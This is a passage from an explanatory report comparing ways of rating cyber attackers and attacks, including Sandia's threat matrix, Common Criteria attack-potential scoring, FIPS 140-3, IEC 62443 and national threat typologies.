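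Some of the wording is nearly identical. At the fourth Cyber Prep level, an attacker may want to impede critical aspects of a mission or "place itself in a position to do so in the future", a phrase that also appears in NIST's description of High intent. The people involved also overlapped. NIST's acknowledgements list Deborah Bodeau and Jennifer Fabius of MITRE as members of the working group, and Fabius appears to be the Jennifer Fabius Greene of the 2009 paper.

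This makes it likely that the 2012 scales drew on Cyber Prep. But the shared phrase also appears in NIST's definition of an advanced persistent threat, which came from an earlier NIST guide, so the scales could have taken it from there.

*Cyber Prep 2.0* (Bodeau and Graubart, 2017) states that it uses the levels of capability, intent and targeting that NIST defined. It also states that its capability levels correspond roughly to the Defense Science Board's tiers, but does not claim that they were derived from those tiers.

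The 2017 version still has five classes of adversary. In its short descriptions, the three attributes rise together, from Very Low on all three in the lowest class to Very High on all three in the highest. The dismissed administrator, with low capability and very high intent, fits none of the five. But Bodeau and Graubart treat the classes as a starting point, and expect an organisation to mix defences from different levels once it has described its adversaries in more detail. They also suggest asking executives who doubt that a given class of attacker would target them how surprised they would be if tomorrow's news reported that it had.

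### Sandia's generic threat matrix

Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US Department of Energy, described attackers by attributes so that electricity companies could learn what capable attackers could do, even though most detailed information about such attackers was classified. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) proposed that an intelligence analyst who knows a group's identity should match it to one of eight numbered levels and give the company only the number. The company would then look up the capabilities for that level, work out how such an attacker could reach its equipment, and plan its defences.

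Level 1 is the most dangerous, so the numbers run in the opposite direction from the Board's tiers. Each level is a profile of seven attributes:

| Level | Technical staff | Time to prepare | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access | Intensity | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hundreds | Up to decades | High | High | High | High | High |
| 2 | Several teams | Up to decades | Medium | High | Medium | High | High |
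| 3 | Several teams | Up to years | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 4 | One team of tens | Up to months | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| 5 | One team of tens | Up to months | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| 6 | One or a few | Up to months | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 7 | One team of tens | Up to years | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 8 | One or a few | Up to weeks | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

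Intensity, stealth and time describe the attacker's commitment. Intensity is what the attacker will risk, which at the high step includes prison or death. The other attributes describe the attacker's resources. The teams at Levels 2 and 3 are small and have limited contact with one another. Kinetic knowledge concerns physical systems and physical attack. Access is the ability to get a member of the group inside a restricted system, whether by planting an employee, blackmailing one or breaking in electronically. A small gang that can bribe a clerk therefore gets credit for that ability, which it would not get in the Board's tiers.

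Duggan and colleagues left money out of the attributes because they thought it hard to translate into actual capability. They treated it as a "multiplier" that can strengthen an attacker without changing its level. They also excluded expertise bought from outside when assessing knowledge, a questionable choice even in 2007, so a rich group with no programmers can hire excellent ones and stay at a low level.

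A utility told that a threat is "Level 4" can plan for a few dozen technical specialists who are expert with computers, have some ability to attack equipment physically, and can place someone inside with limited access. It might respond by restricting what any one employee can do at a substation. But the utility cannot judge how likely an attack is from the level alone, because it does not know who the attackers are or why they would choose an electricity company. NIST's intent and targeting scores address this, but assigning them may require the intelligence that the matrix was designed to conceal.

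A more dangerous level is also not stronger on every attribute. Level 7 is ranked as less dangerous than Level 6 but has more people and more time. Level 3 has greater cyber knowledge than Level 2, so a network that withstands a Level 2 attacker could still fall to a Level 3 one. Duggan and colleagues say only that the levels become more dangerous "in general". That is enough for a warning to a utility, but it would be unsafe to write a contract that treats protection against one level as protection against all the weaker ones.

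The seven attributes allow 3,888 combinations, but the matrix contains only eight. Analysts must assign any other attacker to the level it most resembles. For example, Level 6 is the closest match for a current administrator who acts alone, has medium intensity, stealth and computer skill, has little kinetic knowledge, and takes a few months to prepare. But Level 6 attackers have low access, and his is high. A utility that received only the level number would underestimate his access, which is what makes him dangerous. Giving the utility all seven ratings would avoid this but would reveal more about what the intelligence agencies know.

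Duggan and colleagues based the matrix on professional judgement and tried it on cases from news reports. Their example of a high-level threat was the 2007 attacks that flooded Estonian websites with traffic after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. They inferred high intensity, high stealth and several teams of technical staff. That inference depends on one organisation having been responsible, but many of the attacks came from ordinary computers after someone posted instructions on Russian-language websites. If the attackers were mostly volunteers, most of them would individually belong near the bottom of the matrix. Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that separate attackers would need separate analyses.

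Their middle case, placed at Level 6, is firmer because a court had identified the culprit. Joseph Konopka, who called himself "Dr. Chaos", recruited followers in an online chat room and attacked power and communications equipment. He pleaded guilty to six federal felonies in 2002. Their examples for the lowest levels were vandals, including people in West Virginia who felled trees onto power lines around Halloween. Such vandals cut off service to thousands of customers, so a low level doesn't mean the consequences will be small.

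By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security was using the matrix outside the electricity sector, in security assessments of civilian federal agencies, to give the owners of computer systems an unclassified estimate of the threats they faced. Mateski and colleagues, who worked on the method at Sandia, preferred it to labels such as "hacktivist" and "script kiddie", which they thought encouraged analysts to assume an attacker's resources and motives instead of examining them. They also hoped that defined attributes would help different analysts reach the same result. The three cases from 2007 cannot show whether they do, because that would require several analysts to rate the same attackers independently.

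## Rating the attack instead of the attacker: Common Criteria, FIPS 140 and IEC 62443

NIST and Sandia asked analysts to score attackers they could rarely examine, whereas a laboratory can try an attack on a product and record what it required. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, evaluators score attacks this way and use the scores to pass or fail the product. FIPS 140-3, a standard for cryptographic equipment, also grades protection and lists the safeguards each grade requires. ISA/IEC 62443, for industrial control systems, describes the attacker each grade should withstand. RAND later cited both FIPS 140-3 and ISA/IEC 62443 as models for its security levels for AI developers.

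### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The maker of a firewall, for example, writes a "security target", which sets out what the firewall should protect, against which threats and in what surroundings. An independent laboratory tests the firewall against that document. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The evaluators follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB), to which agencies from twelve countries contributed.

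The maker also chooses how hard the evaluators will look for weaknesses, on a scale from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 (the letters stand for vulnerability assessment and vulnerability analysis). At the lowest level, evaluators search public sources for known flaws. Higher up, they also work through the design documents. They then try the most promising attacks and give each one that succeeds a points score, called its *attack potential*, for the effort it requires.

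Buyers more often see an Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL, which also covers documentation, development and functional testing. According to CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), EAL1 includes AVA_VAN.1, EAL2 and EAL3 AVA_VAN.2, EAL4 AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 AVA_VAN.4, and EAL6 and EAL7 AVA_VAN.5. A product that moves from EAL2 to EAL3 therefore gets more paperwork and testing but doesn't have to resist a stronger attack. The EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, uses the AVA_VAN levels to define vague terms in the Cybersecurity Act, counting AVA_VAN.1 and 2 as "substantial" assurance and AVA_VAN.3 to 5 as "high".

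Laboratories are still moving to the 2022 edition. Some new evaluations may use the previous edition until 31 December 2026, according to a timetable from the evaluation laboratory atsec (2024).

### The five factors

Evaluators give each attack points on five factors and add them up.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
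| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying techniques and the tools for devising new attacks. Restricted knowledge is information the maker shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have critical knowledge.

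The window of opportunity measures how much access to the product an attack needs. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred copies. If an attack takes two weeks but the owner changes the key every week, there is no window and the attack does not count. Equipment is "standard" if anyone can download or readily obtain it. "Specialised" equipment, such as a tool for measuring a chip's power consumption, takes some effort to acquire, and "bespoke" equipment is custom-made, controlled or very expensive.

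The total places the attack in a band:

| Points | Attack potential required | Levels the product can still meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |

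The labels rate attacks, so a product resists attackers only up to the level below its easiest successful attack. If the easiest successful attack on a firewall is Moderate, the firewall resists attackers up to Enhanced-Basic, which is what AVA_VAN.3 requires. AVA_VAN.4 requires resistance to Moderate attackers and AVA_VAN.5 to High ones.

### One attack, scored twice

Suppose an evaluator finds that a specially crafted message makes a firewall let anyone through. Working this out took an expert six weeks with an ordinary computer and a technical manual that the maker gives only to its partners. An attacker can send the message over the Internet at any time. Later, someone posts the manual on a public website.

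| Factor | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks' work | 7 | 7 |
| Expert | 6 | 6 |
| The manual | 3 (restricted) | 0 (public) |
| Unlimited access | 0 | 0 |
| Standard equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 (Moderate) | 13 (Enhanced-Basic) |

The firewall would pass at AVA_VAN.3 if an evaluator did the sum before the leak and fail if they did it afterwards, even though its code had not changed.

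A pass at 16 points also means that the certification body can issue a certificate despite a known working attack. CCMB calls the flaw that such an attack exploits a residual vulnerability. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) states that evaluators are not expected to test for flaws that only a stronger attacker than the claimed one could exploit. A certificate at AVA_VAN.3 therefore means that the laboratory found no successful attack below 14 points.

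The weights sometimes give odd results. A layman who needs seven months, with public information and unlimited access, scores 19, while a team of experts in several fields that breaks the same product in a day with several kinds of custom-made equipment scores 17. CCMB acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and lets certification bodies adjust them for particular technologies. The objection to adding up NIST's ranks applies here too, but less strongly, because the five factors all measure effort, and CCMB points out that an attacker can often trade one for another, for instance by buying better equipment to save time. The weights are still conventions. Replacing a proficient attacker with an expert adds three points, as does a second month of work, but nobody has shown that the two are equivalent.

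### Where motivation went

CCMB describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table used to calculate it has no row for motivation. Motivation is considered earlier, when the maker decides which level to claim, because a valuable target attracts attackers willing to spend more. Whoever writes a security target can score each expected attack with the same table and choose the level that covers the highest score.

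The Defense Science Board's tiers or Sandia's matrix could help with that choice, but a laboratory cannot test whether it is right. Evaluators can establish that a firewall withstands every Enhanced-Basic attack they tried, but not whether its owner's enemies will use stronger attacks. CCMB leaves the risk assessment behind the choice outside Common Criteria.

### Smartcards, and why ratings fall

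The smartcard industry has its own version of the calculation because attackers can buy or steal cards and work on them at leisure. Issuers want to know how much effort it takes to work out an attack the first time and how much to repeat it on another card. The general method dropped this distinction with version 3.1, as the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* notes, but smartcard evaluators kept it. The EU cybersecurity agency ENISA's current rules, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), have evaluators score the two phases, called identification and exploitation, separately and add the results.

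The bands also differ. A total below 16 earns no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 is Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 is Moderate, and 31 or more is High. Each label refers to the level of attacker the card resists, and "Moderate" on a smartcard report is a better result than "Moderate" in the general table.

ENISA assumes that whoever identifies the attack writes a script for it, and that somebody else then follows the script. A laboratory might develop a way to extract a card's key by firing a laser at the chip. Researchers might later publish the method, and it would become routine.

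| Factor | Identification, new method | Identification, published method | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 2 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Cards used | 10 to 29: 1 | 10 to 29: 1 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
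| Total | 16 | 10 | 9 |

While the method is new, the total is 16 + 9 = 25, and the card resists Moderate attackers. The total falls to 10 + 9 = 19 once the method is routine, and the same card then resists only Basic attackers. Two of ENISA's rules cause the drop. Certification bodies set a date after which the work of inventing a method no longer counts, and an attacker needs to be only proficient to follow an available procedure, but an expert to devise one.

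Equipment points fall over time too, so a rating needs a date. As a guide, ENISA treats tools costing up to €10,000 as standard, those between €10,000 and €200,000 as specialised, and anything more expensive as bespoke, and it plans to revise the list as prices fall. Points also fall under the general method when someone gives away a tool that lets a layman do an expert's work. In his lecture slides *Attacking smartcards*, Poll warns that ten-year-old cards "may be easily broken today".

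The assumption that attackers share their scripts is deliberately pessimistic. ENISA concedes that rival criminal organisations may keep a profitable method to themselves. But the assumption gives card makers a good reason to avoid shared secrets. If every card contains the same master key and an attacker extracts it once, the exploitation phase earns no points, because the script includes the key.

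To finish in a reasonable time, evaluators may also use special test cards that have known keys or some defences switched off. A criminal would struggle to get such cards, so using them adds as many as 9 points to the score. The evaluator calculates the score with and without them and normally takes the lower figure. A full test still takes a lot of work. ENISA expects the AVA_VAN.5 testing of a new chip to take about three person-months.

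### FIPS 140-3: a list of protections

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the chips, boxes and programs that hold keys and encrypt data. Its four levels specify what the module must have, without naming an attacker:

- Level 1 requires approved cryptography and ordinary production-grade components. An encryption library on an office laptop can qualify.
- Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens the case, and requires operators to authenticate themselves in a role such as administrator.
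- Level 3 requires the module to identify each operator individually, and to erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a cover.
- Level 4 requires it to detect an attempt to penetrate the case from any direction, and to protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature.

A tester can check these requirements, such as whether the module erases its keys when the lid comes off, without considering who might attack. But the buyer then has to work out which attackers each protection will stop. A tamper-evident seal, for example, helps against a spy who wants to copy a key unnoticed but does little against a thief who does not mind being found out.

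A list of required protections can also overlook some methods of attack. For example, an attacker can sometimes recover a key by measuring a chip's power consumption with the cover still on. According to the vendor Encryption Consulting, FIPS 140-2 did not require tests for such non-invasive attacks, but its successor, FIPS 140-3, requires them at the higher levels.

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which serves the American and Canadian governments, began validating modules to FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and stopped taking most new FIPS 140-2 submissions in April 2022. The main deadline in the changeover is 21 September 2026, after which the CMVP scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list. Agencies may use modules on that list only in existing systems. Gervis (2025) explains in *What Happens on September 21, 2026* that vendors can then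 no longer use an old certificate to support a new federal purchase.

Replacement certificates take time to obtain. In June 2026, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) listed 233 modules in laboratory testing. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, one Intel module waited 250 days for the programme to begin its review and reached the final stage in May 2026, 341 days after it first appeared in the queue. A module may therefore lack a current certificate because it is still in testing or review, so the lack of one is weak evidence of how well the module would resist an attack.

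### IEC 62443: the attacker returns

ISA/IEC 62443 is a family of standards for the control systems that run factories, power grids and water works. It brings the attacker back into the definition of each level. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* lists five, starting with SL 0, which has no requirements. ISAGCA, an industry alliance, gives the same wording for the upper two:

| Level | Violation to resist | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
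|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

A plant's owner divides it into zones of equipment with similar risks, joined by channels that the standard calls conduits, and sets a target level for each zone and conduit. A water company might choose SL 3 for the equipment that adds chlorine and SL 2 for the computers that print monthly reports. Engineers then look up the technical requirements for those levels in 62443-3-3, a part of the standard published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2013).

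SL 1 covers accidents and carelessness, such as an operator ignoring the rules for handling data. For that reason, the ISA Security Compliance Institute (2024), which runs a certification programme for these products, recommends SL 2 as the minimum.

The upper levels are harder to tell apart. SL 3 and SL 4 assume the same means and skills and differ only in the attacker's resources and motivation, which the standard's short definitions do not quantify. An engineer cannot determine how motivated an attacker will be by inspecting a valve controller. In practice, the detailed requirements distinguish the levels, and the description of the attacker mainly helps an owner choose among them.

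The four attributes also rise together, as they do in MITRE's Cyber Prep classes, so an attacker who is high on some and low on others is hard to place. OT Security Notes (2026) puts disgruntled employees at SL 2, hacktivists and organised crime at SL 3, and nation-states at SL 4. But a control engineer with a grudge may have little money, expert knowledge of the plant and very high motivation, which fits SL 2 only on money. Naming actors for each level makes the levels easier to remember, but it also brings back the problem that the Defense Science Board had with its tiers.

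### Would two laboratories agree?

Common Criteria has a clear advantage over the schemes that rate attackers because a product can fail. If its maker claims AVA_VAN.5 and the evaluators break it with an attack worth 21 points, it fails the vulnerability assessment. The evaluators must also record the attack and the reasons for its score, so someone else can recalculate the score and dispute it.

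The total still depends on the evaluator's judgement. CCMB's worked example is a system that asks for a code of four to six different digits. Excluding simple sequences, there are 5,026 possible four-digit codes. A lock-out rule limits an attacker to about one guess a minute, so finding a code takes 2,513 minutes on average, or about 42 hours. CCMB gives the attack a total of 1. But its text assumes "easy" access, which earns 1 point, and the 42 hours of elapsed time earn another, making 2. Since "easy" means less than a day of access, an evaluator could choose "moderate" instead and reach 5. CCMB also describes the result as below Basic, although its table starts Basic at zero. These discrepancies don't change the outcome here, because such a weak system fails at every level.

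A disagreement between evaluators would matter a great deal near a boundary between bands. The Enhanced-Basic band is only four points wide, and the ratings for standard and specialised equipment also differ by four points. If two evaluators disagree only about which of the two an attack needs, and one places the attack in that band, the other must place it in a different one. CCMB suggests intermediate values for borderline cases, which makes the steps smaller but leaves more to the evaluator's judgment.

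Smartcard evaluators have done the most to reach consistent results. They share a catalogue of attacks and worked examples, some of which Schröder presented for the industry's working group in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*. Evaluators must still show that an attack applies to the card they are testing. They often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out in full, and a laboratory is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one product, so it has to extrapolate the time for longer attacks. The maker may challenge the score, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides. These practices are good reasons to expect more agreement than among analysts using Sandia's matrix, but they do not measure that agreement.

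### What the certificate leaves out

An evaluation covers a defined product, configuration and user behaviour, but a real attacker can ignore all three. The alternatives listed in lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) are phishing, using the product in an uncertified way, and attacking the computers around it or the site where its maker develops it. The slides give the example of the German identity card. In 2010 the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, showed that malware on the owner's computer could record the card's PIN, without breaking the chip, if the card reader had no keypad.

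Common Criteria does cover part of the maker's organisation. At most levels, evaluators check how the product is delivered to the customer, the stage at which Soviet technicians reached the typewriters in Project GUNMAN. From EAL3 upwards, they also examine the security of the development site. CCMB's sample checklist includes whether the fence is high enough and whether anyone can open the roller shutters from outside. This is an inspection, so the evaluators don't try to bribe the maker's engineers.

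Chains of attacks are harder to rate. CCMB warns that several flaws with high individual scores may be easier to exploit together, but evaluators can account for this only when all the flaws are in the product. An attack can also start outside it, as when an intruder tricks the firewall's administrator into revealing a password, then logs in and changes the rules. This takes far less effort than the expert's six weeks, but it doesn't affect the rating because it requires no flaw in the firewall. IEC 62443 is broader because it applies to a whole installation and, according to Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, covers people and processes as well as technology.

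## How governments sort attackers by type and motive

When an attack takes a country's banks offline, the government needs to know who did it, because it may have to send in the police, publicly accuse another state or stop buying from a supplier. Many governments publish regular assessments of cyber threats, which usually sort attackers into types by motive. The types are not ranked, although officials often note how skilled each one tends to be.

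### The standard list

In *An Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment*, Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (2022), describes states, criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, thrill-seekers and insiders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) has much the same list and gives more detail on terrorists and thrill-seekers. Together they describe the types as follows:

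| Type | Usual motive | Usual ability |
|---|---|---|
| States and those acting for them | Geopolitical advantage | Frequently the highest, with dedicated staff and extensive planning |
| Criminals | Money | Varies widely |
| Hacktivists | A political or social cause | Generally lower than that of states or organised criminals |
| Terrorists | Disruption or destruction | Historically low, though some may have plenty of money |
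| Thrill-seekers | Curiosity or entertainment | Mostly low; they rely on public tools |
| Insiders | Often a grievance | Need little, because they already have access |

A hacktivist and a thrill-seeker might both deface a ministry's website or publish its embarrassing emails, and the only difference would be their motive.

Insiders are defined by their position inside the target, so they do not belong in a list of motives. The Communications Security Establishment acknowledges that an insider may also belong to any of the other types, and an employee who deletes a database by mistake has no motive. NIST records an attacker's position separately from its intent, which avoids this problem.

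The Canadian agency describes each type's motive only as "primary" and notes that state groups sometimes attack for money. It also ranks attackers to a small extent by reserving the term "advanced persistent threat" for the most skilled, usually states or very proficient criminal groups.

Other bodies use shorter or longer lists. ENISA's threat reports for 2021 and 2022 listed four types: state-sponsored attackers, criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists. The Dutch government's list includes accidents.

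### Sorting by country

The US intelligence community's 2025 annual threat assessment has separate sections on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* has sections on the same four countries and India, then covers cybercrime separately.

States have different aims, so it is more useful for a potential victim to know which country an attacker works for than to know only that it works for a state. According to the Canadian account, China uses its operators for espionage, theft of intellectual property, political influence and the repression of critics abroad. Iran harasses its opponents while trying to control the risk of escalation. Countries with newer programmes concentrate on domestic threats and regional rivals, but also track dissidents abroad.

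These aims help to predict targets. The Canadian centre thinks provincial governments are likely to interest China because they make decisions about trade, mining and energy. It also cites an American indictment over a 2021 operation against members of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a group of legislators critical of Beijing. The members received emails containing a tracking image. Opening the message sent the recipient's location and network address to the attackers, who could then go after the recipient's home router. A legislator in that group had much more reason to expect attention from China than from a ransomware gang.

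Outsiders can check little of this because the Canadian assessment relies partly on classified intelligence. It defines "likely" as 60 to 74 percent and "very likely" as 75 to 89 percent, but the centre says these percentages come from logic, available information and earlier judgements rather than statistical analysis. Sorting attackers by country also requires identifying the country, which a company can rarely do during an intrusion.

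### The Dutch redesign

The Netherlands has done the most to examine its own list of attacker types. For some years its annual cyber security assessment had used a typology that was later described as the product of a "rather intuitive development process". In 2017 de Bruijne, van Eeten and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied whether it needed replacing. Their report, *Towards a new cyber threat actor typology*, examined how far recent research and practice supported the existing types, what criteria a new typology should meet, and what typology the available knowledge and incident data could support.

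De Bruijne and colleagues chose a hybrid method. The deductive half sets out the dimensions on which attackers can differ and derives types from them, while the inductive half starts from data on incidents. Each can correct a weakness in the other. Reasoning alone may produce types that match no known attacker, and incident data cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and seldom record the attacker's motive. The researchers called their typology tentative and meant the government to repeat the exercise as new evidence arrived.

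A Delft lecturer's slides probably show the outcome. Nadeem, in *Threats and Testing*, lists five dimensions (target, expertise, resources, organisation and motivation) and eleven types of attacker. She does not cite the 2017 study, but her types fit the changes that the government later described making to the Delft typology. Five of the eleven are kinds of criminal:

- Extortionists hold documents or a service hostage for money.
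- Information brokers trade stolen documents.
- Crime facilitators rent out tools and networks of hijacked computers to other attackers.
- Digital robbers steal money from financial institutions.
- Scammers and fraudsters deceive people, for instance by impersonating someone.

The other six are state actors, state-sponsored networks, hacktivists, terrorists, insiders and "crackers", who break in to show off. The five criminal types all have the same motive, money, but differ in their targets and in how they make it.

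The government adopted the Delft typology the following year, with changes. In its *Cyber Security Assessment Netherlands* (2018), the national coordinator for security and counterterrorism (NCTV) merged the criminal types on the grounds that they did not differ characteristically in the threat they posed. It also merged states with state-sponsored groups because it lacked the information to tell them apart.

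Later data support the first merger, though it is debatable on the definitions, since an extortionist threatens a hospital's access to its files and an information broker threatens their secrecy. *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2025*, the Dutch text of the coordinator's 2025 assessment, reports that the national data protection authority investigated 112 ransomware attacks from 2024 and that the attackers stole data in at least 53 percent of them. Many extortionists were therefore also information thieves.

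The second merger has a different reason. The analysts could not observe whether a group belongs to a state or merely works for one reliably enough to fill in two separate rows, although the distinction could matter a great deal to a foreign ministry.

### The threat matrix

The Dutch used the types to build a table of who threatens whom. Part of the 2018 version looks like this:

| Attacker | Government | Critical services | Private organisations | Members of the public |
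|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and state-sponsored groups | Espionage, information manipulation | Sabotage, disruption, espionage | Espionage, system manipulation | Espionage |
| Criminals | Disruption, system manipulation, information theft | Disruption, system manipulation | Information theft, information manipulation, disruption, system manipulation | Information manipulation, disruption, system manipulation, information theft |
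| Terrorists | Sabotage | Sabotage | – | – |
| Vandals and script kiddies | Disruption, information theft | Disruption, information theft | Disruption, information theft | Information theft |
| Insiders | Information theft, disruption | Information theft, disruption | Information theft, disruption | – |

Disruption is temporary, whereas sabotage lasts a very long time and may destroy something. System manipulation means taking over computers to attack others. An entry appears if analysts think the attacker has both the intention and the tools, or if someone has already seen such an attack.

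A water company can see from the second column that states and terrorists are the attackers who might want to disable it permanently. But the table makes motive look more informative than it is. NCTV defines espionage as the copying or removal of information by a state or a state-sponsored group, and calls the same act "information theft" when anyone else does it, so the first two rows differ partly by definition. Vandals and insiders have identical entries for all three kinds of organisation, although a company would defend against them in quite different ways.

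The assessment's table includes terrorists because of their ambitions, though the assessment states that jihadists had not yet carried out a terrorist attack by digital means or developed the ability to do so.

### How labels shifted in Britain

People can classify an attacker differently when the politics around it change. In *What's in a Name?*, Brett and Reid examined British government announcements and articles from the BBC, Mail Online and *The Guardian* published between April 2019 and March 2023. They sorted the descriptions of attackers into six categories and counted how often each appeared over time. The categories were attackers with personal or other non-financial motives, companies, criminals, "white hats" who look for flaws to help, hacktivists and nation states.

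After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, writers referred less to generic gangs and more to sophisticated gangs and to criminals with a government's approval. For example, *The Guardian* called the group REvil a "ransomware gang" in January 2020, but in June 2021 described it as protected by Russian intelligence or the Russian government. Descriptions of companies as under a state's influence also became more common. There were almost three times as many when the British government banned TikTok from its devices in 2023 as when it excluded Huawei from the 5G network in 2020.

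Brett and Reid do not claim to know whether the labels changed because writers had come to treat cybercrime as a matter of national security or because states had become more active, and they could not have determined this with their method. They found the turning points by looking for spikes on a graph, then searched the articles for events that might explain them. Because they pooled official and media texts, their figures do not show how the government's own language changed. They also report no test of whether a second reader would have sorted the articles the same way.

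The evidence that writers used terms loosely is firmer. Six articles each used eight different terms for a single attacker. The word "hacker" appeared in 46 percent of articles and across nearly every sub-category. Writers also attributed ransomware to several types of criminal and several types of state actor, so the kind of attack did not determine the label.

### Attackers who fit two types

Some states steal money. *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2025* notes that North Korean hackers have taken cryptocurrency from Dutch organisations, among others. These hackers are criminals if attackers are sorted by motive, but state actors if they are sorted by employer.

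Criminals can also work for a state or under its protection. In OM's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026), Dutch prosecutors and police conclude that criminal groups are becoming intertwined with state actors. Skill has also become a less reliable way to tell the two apart. Security Delta's *Trends in Security Information* describes criminal groups that pool their specialities in attacks approaching the level of a state's. It still distinguishes these groups from states by motive, since they act for themselves, but notes that the two sometimes overlap or cooperate.

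Brett and Reid suggest treating these cases as a spectrum of delegation. A state employs some hackers directly, directs others under looser contracts, and tolerates others. In coverage of the Colonial Pipeline attack, references to all three relationships rose at once, which suggests that different writers placed the attack at different points on the spectrum. A spectrum describes such groups better than a choice between "state" and "criminal", but placing a group on it requires the information that the Dutch analysts lacked in 2018.

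A hacktivist group that takes orders from a government will choose targets for that government's reasons, whatever cause it announces, so classifying it by motive requires knowing how independent it is. In 2018 the Dutch government judged that hacktivists posed no threat to national security. By 2025 its two intelligence services had investigated a number of pro-Russian hacktivist groups and found that the Russian government supported all of them to some degree. Some of these groups had flooded Dutch websites with traffic during that June's NATO summit. The Canadian centre assesses only that some pro-Russian groups likely have links to the Russian government. The two assessments are compatible, because the Dutch finding covers only the groups that the services investigated, and support "to some degree" could mean anything from encouragement to orders.

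Private companies sell both attacks and the means to carry them out. In its chart of how states organise their hacking, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security distinguishes:

- front companies, which a state sets up and controls to hide its own operators
- contractors and freelancers, who carry out attacks for a state client
- research institutes, spyware vendors and exploit brokers, who supply technology, staff or ready-made exploits

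According to the Dutch assessment, Chinese companies provide malware and attack infrastructure, while research institutions look for flaws in firewalls, routers and other equipment at the edge of a network. Canada judges it very likely that countries with newer cyber programmes buy abilities on this market that they could not develop themselves.

An attack by a contractor involves two motives, because the contractor wants a fee and the client wants the information. The client's motive predicts the target, so classifying the contractor as a criminal or a company would tell a potential victim little.

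People with very small budgets can buy from the same market. In January 2018, floods of traffic disrupted several Dutch banks, the tax authority and DigiD, the login system for government services, and the press speculated about who was responsible. Police arrested an 18-year-old, who told them he had paid €40 to use a "stresser", a service meant for testing how much traffic a system can take. DutchNews.nl (2026), citing the latest Dutch cybercrime monitor, reported that offenders now pay for whatever expertise they lack.

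Attackers sometimes pose as a different type. Whoever attacked the organisers of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left signs pointing to North Korea, but public reports blamed Russia, whose team had been excluded over doping. Such deception takes little effort when different types of attacker already share tools. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, used a leaked exploit that analysts attribute to the US National Security Agency and that another group had made public.

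### What motive is good for

A wrong guess about motive can lead a victim to respond in the wrong way. In June 2017 the NotPetya program spread from Ukraine through an update to accounting software. It locked victims' files and displayed a ransom demand, like criminal ransomware, but it had no means of restoring the files, so paying was useless. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall software on 45,000 computers. The United States, Britain and Denmark attributed the attack to Russia, and its apparent purpose was to destabilise Ukraine. A victim who recognised the attack as sabotage would have gone straight to the backups.

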